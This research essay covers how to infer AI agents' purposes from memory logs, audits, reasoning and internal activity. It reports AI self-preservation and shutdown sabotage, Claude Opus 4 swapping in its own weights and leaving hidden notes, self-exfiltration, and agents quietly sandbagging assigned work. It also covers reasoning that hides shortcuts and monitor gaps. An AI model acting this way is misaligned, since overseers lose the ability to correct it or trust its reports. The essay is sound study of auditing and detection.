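Sending the record was part of the best plan for a diagnosis only if the X-ray was unclear, so the log entry fits the doctor's explanation in that case and counts against it if the X-ray was clear. But a doctor who wanted only the fee would have sent the record in both cases. The entry can therefore rule out diagnosis as the purpose, but to prove that diagnosis was the purpose, the auditor would have to show that the doctor would have acted differently under every other plausible purpose.

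Sometimes the order of the entries is enough to rule out a reason for access. If the doctor had sent the record before taking the X-ray, sending it could not have helped with the diagnosis, because the practice works only on X-rays. More often the auditor needs facts that an access log doesn't contain, such as how clear the image was.

To rule out a purpose, an auditor must also assume that the person plans well and sees the situation as the auditor does. A doctor who misjudged a clear X-ray would leave the same log entry as one who acted out of greed. The problem is worse with language models, which often take unnecessary steps. By this definition, an agent's routine memory checks often don't count as being for its task, though there is nothing sinister about them.

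*Privacy through Accountability*, by some of the same researchers, describes a program that checks audit logs against privacy laws. The program can check conditions about timing automatically, but it leaves conditions about purposes and beliefs for someone to check by other means. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), Tschantz and colleagues extended their earlier definition from actions to the use of information, which is closer to the case of an agent reading a note.

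#### Writing rules that a log can test

Some privacy policies forbid using information for a particular purpose, such as marketing, while others allow it only for listed purposes, such as treatment and billing. The second kind is easier to enforce from a log, because the auditor only has to rule out the permitted purposes, without identifying the real one.

A company could make its rules for an agent's memory easier to enforce by specifying when the agent may open a note. "Do not use the audit schedule to avoid audits" is a rule about motive, and enforcing it against the expenses agent would probably take rerun tests. "Open the audit schedule only when preparing papers for the auditors" is much easier to check. If the agent fetched that note by name while filing an ordinary claim, it broke the rule, whatever its aim. The log would need to distinguish such a fetch from a general search that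 happened to return the note, and to link each read to the agent's task at the time.

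## Audits of models with hidden objectives

To rule out a purpose from an access log, an investigator has to assume that the person whose access was logged plans well, and better records don't remove the need for that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer who knew what an agent would do in every possible situation still couldn't work out its goal from that knowledge alone. Their paper is about how machines might learn what people want, but the proof applies equally to an AI model with a hidden objective.

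Some researchers train a model to have a particular goal, then see whether investigators who don't know the goal can find it.

### One behaviour, many goals

The proof needs only a few premises. An agent has a goal, written as a reward function *R*, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. It also has a decision procedure *p* that turns the goal into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. The agent's behaviour π, meaning the action it takes in every situation, is the result:

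*p*(*R*) = π

The observer knows the agent's behaviour and has to infer both its decision procedure and its goal. Behaviour alone can't rule out any goal, because for every goal there is some decision procedure that would produce the same behaviour. For example, the procedure could ignore the goal and simply act in the observed way.

The expenses agent has two actions to choose from, filing on Monday and filing on Friday. Suppose reruns show that it files on Monday when the auditors take their sample on Fridays, and on Friday when they take it on Mondays. At least three explanations fit:

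| Reward for missing the sample | Reward for being sampled | Decision procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Pick the action with the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | Pick the action with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Ignore rewards and file on the day without a sample |

The first agent is dodging the audit. The second would rather be audited but always does the opposite of what it wants, and the third doesn't care and follows a fixed habit. The reruns ruled out an agent that likes Mondays and picks what it likes. More reruns couldn't tell the remaining three apart, because they make the same choice every time.

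### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

The second agent in the table seems absurd, and most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann tested that intuition by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.
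2. Some empty explanations contain almost nothing else. One is that the agent has no preferences and just behaves this way. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and adds that it picks the highest reward.
3. These empty explanations are therefore among the simplest.
4. Reversing both the goal and the decision procedure takes only a few extra characters, so the correct explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.
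5. A realistic explanation also has to specify how biased, forgetful or short-sighted the agent is, which makes it longer than the empty ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first four steps for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fifth is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that people disagree about which choices are rational and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

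An auditor who always preferred the simplest explanation could conclude that the expenses agent filed on Monday because it wanted to file on Monday, which adds no information beyond the log.

### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". People often agree when they infer one another's goals, so they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly sensible behaviour looks like. Investigators can't get those assumptions from observation alone, but they can state them openly so that others can challenge them.

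An auditor can reasonably start by assuming that the agent is competent. An agent that finds the right receipts and fills in forms correctly probably isn't choosing the worst option during audits. If the auditor assumes that the agent acts optimally, they can learn much more from observing it in varied situations. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that observations of an optimal agent across a wide enough range of environments can determine its reward function, apart from harmless differences such as doubling every reward.

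Language models don't always meet that standard. They may also lack information that the auditor has, as OpenClaw may have when it deleted Summer Yue's email.

The theorem also covers only behaviour. Investigators may be able to examine an AI model's training data, written reasoning and internal calculations. These need interpretation too, but an audit of a model with a known goal can test whether the interpretations are right.

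### Finding a goal that someone planted

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and avoid revealing it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the designers didn't intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams who didn't know the objective detected it. The paper contrasts this with another 2025 exercise, in which access to only a model's inputs and outputs was not enough to identify deliberately underperforming models.

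Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark that an AI investigator can attempt many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. Half the versions learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from documents that described it. Sheshadri's team then trained all 56 versions not to confess.

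The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and finished with ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model | 58.0% |
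| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of those three methods without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated search for bad behaviour | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper was a second model that generated many varied prompts. It made a large difference because the investigator often didn't use its tools. The investigator never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

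Having a model write the user's side of the conversation can reveal what it was trained on. The version that favoured Anthropic researchers produced imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then asked for feedback while posing as an employee of different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed the favouritism.

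How the models were trained affected the results as much as the choice of tool did. Across all the tools, success averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and then had tougher training that explicitly penalised confessions. No tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points in the hardest group. A company that tested its audit methods only on the easiest group could become far too confident in them.

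#### How the investigator went wrong

Some tools made the investigator perform worse by suggesting an explanation for it to pursue. After reading Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised on its own. Petri's standard scenarios largely involve opportunities for serious sabotage, so its transcripts tend to suggest motives like self-preservation. Starting with an alarming transcript could mislead human investigators in the same way.

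Altering the models' internal activity to make them more honest often led them to confess to misalignment they didn't have. Researchers can recognise a false confession when they know what behaviour was planted, but someone investigating a real incident might believe it.

The investigator also noticed a real pattern but attributed it to the wrong motive. One model became more and more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and the summaries described this directly, but the investigator interpreted it as flattery of the user.

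### What a known answer can and can't test

Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 60% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to understand the scorer, but nobody could check that figure because the true motives in a real incident are unknown. Researchers could test the method on agents with planted goals. They could train some agents to seek answers and others to study the scorer, give the transcripts to the same AI analyst, and count how many motives it labels correctly.

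A similar test would work for memory logs. Some copies of the expenses agent could have a planted goal of avoiding audits, and others could have a preference for clearing their work on Mondays. One group of investigators would get only the log of operations, a second would also get the text of the notes, and a third would get the chance to run the agent again. The differences between their scores would show how much each kind of evidence contributes.

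Such a test should also include agents with no planted goal. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so its success rates don't measure how often an investigator would wrongly conclude that an ordinary model has one. This error rate matters a great deal if most of the agents under investigation have no hidden goal.

Planted goals may also be easier to find than goals that emerge by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant a goal changes a small, recognisable part of a model, while an unplanned goal might develop more diffusely. The documentation of a model's planted behaviour can also be unreliable. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them to test a new audit method. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses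 to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an untrained model. Only seven passed, and the new method worked on all of them. An investigator who failed to find the documented behaviour in one of the other six might have described that model accurately.

### Written reasoning under pressure

Written reasoning is often the most direct evidence of a goal. OpenAI has a system that monitors this reasoning, but it wasn't running during the Hugging Face attack. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes an estimate from OpenAI's report that the system would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the breach.

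Training can unintentionally make this evidence less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026). Over the run, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

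Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If a shortcut and an honest solution are equally likely at the outset, and the reasoning behind an honest solution never mentions a shortcut, then an open admission is equally strong evidence of a shortcut at the start and end of the run. Finding no mention of a shortcut lowers the probability of one to about 10% with the figure from the start of the run, but only to about 27% with the figure from the end.

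If training penalises certain words, a model can learn to leave them out much as it learns any other habit, so their absence doesn't show that the model was trying to hide anything. A model's failure to mention a shortcut is therefore only weak evidence of either innocence or scheming.

A model's reasoning can be incomplete even without a penalty. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers put a hint about the answer into a question. Models often switched to the hinted answer, but their reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases.

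Newer models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack. Models also differ in how well they control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet. An investigator should therefore check how a model's reasoning behaves in tests before relying on it to explain an incident.

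### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model leaves its reasons out of the text, investigators can look for them in its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it produces each word. Several tools make parts of this activity readable. A sparse autoencoder separates the activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. An activation oracle is a second model trained to describe the activity in ordinary language.

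Tools that read a model's internal activity are most useful for suggesting where to look. One group of AuditBench models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary conversation. With a sparse autoencoder, it identified the behaviour in 8 runs, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14. But two methods that only prompted the model in varied ways reached 15, so reading the internal activity wasn't essential even here.

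The five tools of this kind raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On the groups given the tougher training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The readings can also contain noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe improvements to the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. The new version discards sources of poor readings and filters out spurious words.

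Even an accurate reading may not reveal a purpose. If a tool showed that the expenses agent was representing "audit" as it chose Monday, the agent might have been dodging the sample, seeking quicker payment, or ignoring a note it had just read. To find out whether the concept affected the choice, a tester would have to suppress the concept and rerun the agent, as with a stored note. The false confessions in AuditBench show that such changes can have side effects, so the tester would also need to suppress unrelated concepts for comparison.

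Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made earlier.

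Nobody seems to have tried these tools in the Hugging Face case. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's report and found no use of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in either. Investigators may still be able to use the tools, because anyone who has the original model and the exact text it received can run that text through the model again and recompute its internal activity almost exactly. A log therefore doesn't have to store that activity.

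### Lessons from ape language research

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, think that researchers have been too quick to see scheming in AI behaviour. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The most famous evidence was anecdotal. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned 132 signs, signed "water" and "bird" when she first saw a swan. She could have been coining a compound word or naming two things in front of her. Researchers who had raised the animals like children tended to choose the more impressive interpretation.

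The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast, but when he recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly requesting an orange, with no grammatical structure. A more mundane explanation fitted the full record better: the apes had learned that making lots of signs got them food or tickles.

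Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on AI scheming. They say it relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions and clear theories, and uses language that assumes mental states no one has demonstrated. In many experiments, researchers give a model a goal, tell it to pursue that goal at all costs, and then show that it breaks a rule to do so. Such results may show what the model can do under strong instructions, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do without them.

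The critics of anecdotal evidence for scheming want better methods because they take the risk seriously. Their criticism also applies to reassuring anecdotes. Anthropic's research model looked careful in one transcript, but in reruns it usually carried on. Counting every run protects against both false alarms and false reassurance.

### Did the models want to stay on?

Research on shutdown shows that a control condition can change the explanation for a model's behaviour. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their computer. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, which looks like self-preservation.

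Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected a duller cause. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), they read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar setting. Whenever the model had been told to allow a shutdown but didn't comply, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. It had two instructions that conflicted, to solve the problems and to let itself be shut down, and didn't know which came first. They then varied the situation, with 1,000 runs of each version:

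| Version | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing a shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

They counted a run as a failure if the model did anything other than immediately request the next problem, even if it only looked around first. So the 7% doesn't mean the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

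The fourth version is the most informative because a model that valued its own survival should have resisted more when it faced permanent replacement, and Gemini complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of the last three versions, over 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that resistance might appear in a larger sample or a different setting. The models may also have realised that the threat wasn't real. In 89% of the failures in the second version, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

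Unclear instructions don't fully explain why models resist shutdown. Palisade also tried clearer prompts, and *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that they reduced resistance without ending it, even when the prompt gave shutdown priority over all other instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's prompts in their own setting and confirmed that Palisade's worked less well than the ones they had written. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. A drive to survive doesn't predict that difference, though the models could still have a weak one.

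A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that the explanation missed the main danger. An agent that wants to finish almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, and developers can't explicitly forbid every harmful step that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied that the experiment gave little evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation, which is different from resisting shutdown to finish a particular task.

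Under the counterfactual definition of intent, a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems intends to prevent the shutdown, because it would have no reason to touch the script if the computer were going to stay on anyway. But it intends this as a means of finishing the problems. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, though it matters less to someone who needs to switch the agent off and can't. A clearer instruction can remove the conflict for a model whose goal is to finish its work, but might do little to stop one whose goal is to survive.

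Fortune (2026) reports on a more recent University of California study in which models acted to prevent other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human patterns of protecting others, avoiding harm to other agents in general, or showing something like "AI solidarity". Each explanation fits the behaviour, but they predict different results if the experimenters change who is under threat. A model with a special loyalty to other AI systems should do less for a human colleague facing dismissal, while one that avoids harming agents in general should protect both. A model that tried just as hard to save an ordinary spreadsheet program its task depended on would probably be protecting the task.

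## Notes to later sessions as evidence of scheming

In the shutdown experiments, everything the models did to stay on happened within a single run. A model that pursued a hidden objective over several sessions might have to pass information from one to the next, and an investigator could find that information in its memory. In 2025 testers reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had left notes for future instances of itself.

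### The notes from Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, to examine the early version before the model's release in May 2025. Apollo's tests put a model in a situation where deceiving its operators would help it achieve a goal. In all but one task, the prompt gives the model that goal, such as promoting renewable energy, and sometimes adds that nothing else matters.

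Anthropic's system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, quotes Apollo's findings that the model left "hidden notes to future instances of itself" and tried to write self-spreading programs and forge legal documents. Apollo interpreted all of these as efforts to undermine the developers' intentions, but thought they would probably have failed in practice.

Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, published a month later, reproduces one note from a transcript labelled Opus 4. The operators of TrendTalk, an invented online platform, planned to install a new model focused on user engagement. The old model replaced the new one with a copy of itself and checked the file size to confirm the swap. It then wrote a file for the "new" model, "which is actually still me". In the file, it recommended requiring real names, approving comments before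 they appear, banning harmful topics and having experts check facts.

In a memory store, that file would look like a routine policy memo. The evidence of scheming is in the reasoning and file transfers around it, which a log of memory operations might not include. The reasoning also suggests that the model wrote the note because its goal came from the prompt, which a copy with the same weights might not receive. Apollo thinks such notes give the later version the context it needs to keep following the goal.

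Apollo concluded that the early version couldn't cause catastrophic harm by scheming, but advised against "deploying this model either internally or externally" because it deceived so often in these tests.

Anthropic replied that the findings were largely, but not entirely, due to a fault it had not yet fixed, which made the early version too willing to obey harmful system prompts. It added that none of Apollo's tests used a typical prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant, and that company names like "SocialMedia Co." made the scenarios look artificial. It still called the increase over its previous model highly concerning.

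Apollo later ran the same tests on the released model. Scheming had roughly halved when the prompt only stated a goal or gave none, but it had not changed significantly when the prompt stated that nothing else mattered. This doesn't fit well with Anthropic's explanation, because a model that had become less obedient to harmful prompts should have improved under the most forceful ones. Perhaps the fix covered only plainly harmful requests, and so didn't apply to promoting renewable energy.

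Apollo also became less sure of its own advice. It now says it should have recommended finding the cause and doing more safety training before any deployment.

### Findings from 2026

In the summaries of its 2026 tests in *Scheming research*, Apollo Research doesn't mention notes to later instances. It found low rates of covert deception in GPT-5.4 Thinking. On 9 July it reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. By then OpenAI's agents, a few of them running on Sol, had started the message board from which they attacked Hugging Face. Both can be true, but a summary like Apollo's rules out little, because it compares models and covers only catastrophic scheming.

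In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception. The violations it did find occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model) and were aimed at finishing the user's task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

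Notes to later sessions have become an ordinary product feature. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can keep notes across context windows in Codex, its coding agent, so that it doesn't have to keep compressing a long job into summaries. The existence of a note is therefore no reason for suspicion, and an investigator has to look at the note's contents and what the agent was doing when it wrote them.

### When scheming needs memory

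Whether a scheming agent needs notes depends on where it gets its goal and the facts it acts on. Suppose training gave the expenses agent a tendency to avoid audits. The tendency is in its weights, so it persists across sessions without a note. But if the agent learns in one session that auditors draw their samples on Fridays, it won't know this in a later session unless it stored the fact or can look it up again. If every claim form included the sampling schedule, the agent could keep avoiding audits without storing anything in memory.

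An agent that got its goal from the text of one session, as in the TrendTalk case, also has to pass that goal to later sessions. If its plan has several steps and a later session needs to know which ones are done, the agent has to pass on a record of its progress as well.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview relies partly on this need for communication. An instance that came across text that set off bad behaviour, or devised a complex plan, could share this with other instances only through channels such as code and messages, which monitors or employees may read. Anthropic expects that someone would probably notice if such information spread to hundreds of instances over a few days.

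Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an incident at the company involving agents that shared a notebook while doing safety research. One agent grew uneasy because the task amounted to making training data that could get past safety monitoring. It stopped looking for new techniques, only polished existing ones, and recorded this decision in the notebook. Later agents followed its example. Automated scores still looked normal, and nobody noticed the refusal for three days.

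The notebook did show what had happened, consistent with Anthropic's argument, but someone opened it only because progress was slow. Although the agents were departing from their instructions, the first one had written down its decision where its employer could read it, which counts against calling this scheming.

#### What a clean log can miss

In one of Anthropic's own tests, researchers trained a model to insert bugs into code only after it had been used across several contexts with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed this behaviour, though audits in three earlier exercises had caught their misaligned models. Anthropic's monitoring of ordinary use does detect the bugs. Auditors who start every test with a fresh memory would never trigger the behaviour, however carefully they read the results.

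A goal in the weights is harder still to find in a log. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes with approval Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which includes scheming within a single pass of the model's calculations, even if the output looks harmless. Anthropic thinks a model can't do very elaborate planning this way, but doing slightly worse work on certain tasks requires neither elaborate planning nor notes.

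#### How much each finding is worth

Finding an incriminating note changes the probability that an agent is scheming far more than finding none. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of agents under investigation are scheming, that 30% of those leave an incriminating note, and that only 1 innocent agent in 10,000 leaves one like it. A schemer is then 3,000 times as likely as an innocent agent to leave such a note, and finding one raises the probability of scheming from 1% to about 97%. Finding no note lowers the probability only from 1% to 0.7%, because most schemers in this example don't leave one.

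A clean log would be strong evidence of innocence only if nearly every scheming agent had to write something down and the log covered every place it could write. The second condition is hard to meet, since OpenAI's agents left messages in a package store and on public wikis.

The value of an incriminating note depends most on how often innocent agents leave one, assumed here to be 1 in 10,000. If 3% of them did, finding a note would raise the probability that the agent is scheming to only about 9%. The investigator therefore has to ask what else could have produced the note.

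### Other explanations for an incriminating note

A prompt with a line like "nothing else matters" may lead a model to role-play a ruthless AI. Anthropic reports that early versions of Claude Opus 4 often played characters with undesirable goals, while the final model did so only when a prompt fairly directly invited it. An investigator can rerun the session without the dramatic lines. If the model stops writing the note, those lines explain much of the behavior, though a real user might write an equally dramatic prompt and get the same result.

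Some early versions of an Anthropic model adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from published research transcripts that had entered their training data. Anthropic found this only in rare contexts and largely eliminated it. A note that borrows phrases from such transcripts may reveal more about the training data than about a plan. A note with the correct server name and next step is harder to dismiss, because the model had to work those out during the session. A borrowed persona can still cause harm if the model acts on it.

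In another of Anthropic's tests, the prompt falsely told Claude Opus 4 that it had already copied itself out of the company's servers and that a file called progress.txt, which the testers had made up, documented its earlier efforts. The model read the file and continued without questioning whether it should. Anthropic attributes this to excessive deference to its user, who appeared to be a past instance of itself. Someone who later found the file without knowing who wrote it could mistake the testers' invention for the model's own plan. The model's willingness to continue is evidence that it obeys notes, not that it has a standing wish to escape.

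If a model suspects a test, it may treat the whole scenario as fiction, so an incriminating note is weaker evidence of scheming. It may also behave unusually well, so a clean log is less reassuring. Apollo had to change its scenarios because models noticed implausible file sizes and dates, but in a brief check it found that models mentioned the test in their reasoning and acted on this in fewer than 1% of cases. In May 2026 it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness it had seen. For a later audit, Anthropic chose case studies in which the model never mentioned a test, but it says this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

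A note can also be incriminating without being secret. In one extreme scenario, Claude Opus 4 learned that it was about to be retrained for military work and sent a copy of its weights to an outside organisation. It then wrote a file for "future instances", called ethical_decision_log.txt, which gave the date, what it had done and three reasons for doing it. The file is unusually direct evidence of intent, but it is poor evidence that the model was trying to hide anything, because it is a signed account of an unauthorised act, left on the company's own machine.

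### Screening a million sessions

These checks take time, so a company with millions of sessions needs an automatic detector to choose which ones to examine. Suppose it has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 involve scheming. The detector catches 90% of the scheming sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

true alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Because scheming is so rare, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real, even though the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of innocent sessions. If 1,000 of the sessions involved scheming, the same detector would produce 900 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so nearly half the alarms would be real.

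A second test on the flagged sessions can help enormously, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In each row below, the second test also catches 90% of the scheming sessions it sees:

| Second test | True alarms left | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Independent, wrongly flags 0.1% | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Independent, wrongly flags 5% | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
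| Repeats half of the first test's false alarms | 8.1 | 500 | 1.6% |

Two AI models that read the same notes are likely to resemble the last row. A user writing a story about a rogue AI could fool both for the same reason. A rerun test is more independent because it measures what the agent does when the circumstances change. Rerunning every session 20 times would take about 20 million runs, far too many to be practical, but rerunning only the 1,009 flagged sessions would take about 20,000.

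The second test can't recover the scheming session that the first test missed, and on average it misses one of the nine that the first test caught. To estimate how many scheming sessions go undetected, the company would also have to examine some unflagged sessions.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% looks optimistic given Anthropic's monitoring figures for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's two main monitors flagged about 1% of internal traffic, nearly all of it presumably harmless. A second stage removes 95% of one monitor's flags, and a summarising tool narrows the rest to around 30 summaries a week for a researcher to read. When Anthropic mixed five transcripts of staged misbehaviour into a day's traffic, four made it through every stage. However, the second stage filtered out two real incidents, flagged by the first, in which the model had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs.

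The assumption that scheming is rare seems reasonable for such traffic. Anthropic's pipeline detected the model being dishonest about its rule-breaking, or making it harder to notice, in fewer than 2 completions per million. The true rate per session could be much higher, because a session contains many completions and the pipeline may miss some cases.

### Counting cases from users' posts

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, looks for scheming outside laboratories by collecting what people post on X about their AI systems. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the Observatory reduced 3.39 million posts to 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The researchers searched for posts that combined certain keywords with a screenshot or a link to a conversation. A cheap model discarded almost 95%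 of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining 183,420 for evidence of scheming. The researchers kept the 895 that scored at least 5 out of 9 and merged duplicates.

Not all of the 698 incidents are cases of scheming. A score of 5 requires behaviour that looks like "misalignment and/or covertness", so an agent that openly ignored an instruction can qualify. Almost three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, one scored 8, and none scored 9. The one that scored 8 was MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, which was manipulative but hardly covert, since the agent published its own account of it.

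The screening problem applies here too. The 895 posts are about 0.5% of those that Opus 4.6 scored, so a false-alarm rate of 0.5% could account for all of them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the model on 52 posts, and it agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but 52 posts are far too few to measure a 0.5% error rate. Users can also fake screenshots or misunderstand what they see. The researchers instructed the model to give doubtful posts lower scores, but they accept that some inauthentic ones may remain.

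Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while the posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7. A constant rate of false alarms would have made incidents rise by the same factor as the posts, so something else must have changed. Agents may have behaved worse, or people may have given them more work and more access. Nobody knows how many sessions the posts were drawn from, so we can't tell from these figures whether the average session became riskier.

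Eastern Eye (2026) reports that by August the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 loss-of-control incidents in 2026. That averages a little over 200 a month, below the March figure, so either the rise didn't continue or the two counts used different rules. Software developers posted most of the cases. The observatory believes its total is too low, because it includes an incident only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it.

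This requirement skews the sample for scheming as well as shrinking it. An agent that successfully hides what it is doing gives its user nothing to post, so the collection favours open misbehaviour and failed concealment. Few users would see a suspicious note unless they happened to open the memory file. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has a similar limitation because it relies mostly on public reports, with a few cases that companies shared anonymously. It can't rule out much more severe incidents that nobody caught or disclosed. But it grades deception as well as how far an agent overstepped its task, which makes it easier to separate scheming from recklessness.

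Posts are more useful as leads. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest contacting the person who posted when an investigator needs more certainty. If the post shows a note to a later session, the investigator should ask for the whole transcript and the memory file's history before the user deletes them.

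## Using memory records to hold people and companies accountable

A court can often decide who is liable for harm caused by an AI agent without working out what the agent was trying to do, although an investigator would have to work that out before calling the agent a schemer. An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. Courts instead consider what the people and companies responsible for the agent told it to do, what they knew and what they could have foreseen.

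Some claims do depend on intent, but on a person's intent rather than the agent's. Fraud, for instance, generally requires proof that someone knowingly deceived someone else. If an employee told the expenses agent to file on Mondays to escape the audit, the stored instruction would be evidence of the employee's intent, regardless of how the agent interpreted it.

Many other claims do not require intent. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design or a missing warning without proof that it was careless. Regulations require some conduct, such as keeping logs, and forbid other conduct, such as misleading customers. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a private suit in California, lists strict liability and negligence claims for both design and failure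 to warn. None of its counts requires proof of what an AI system intended.

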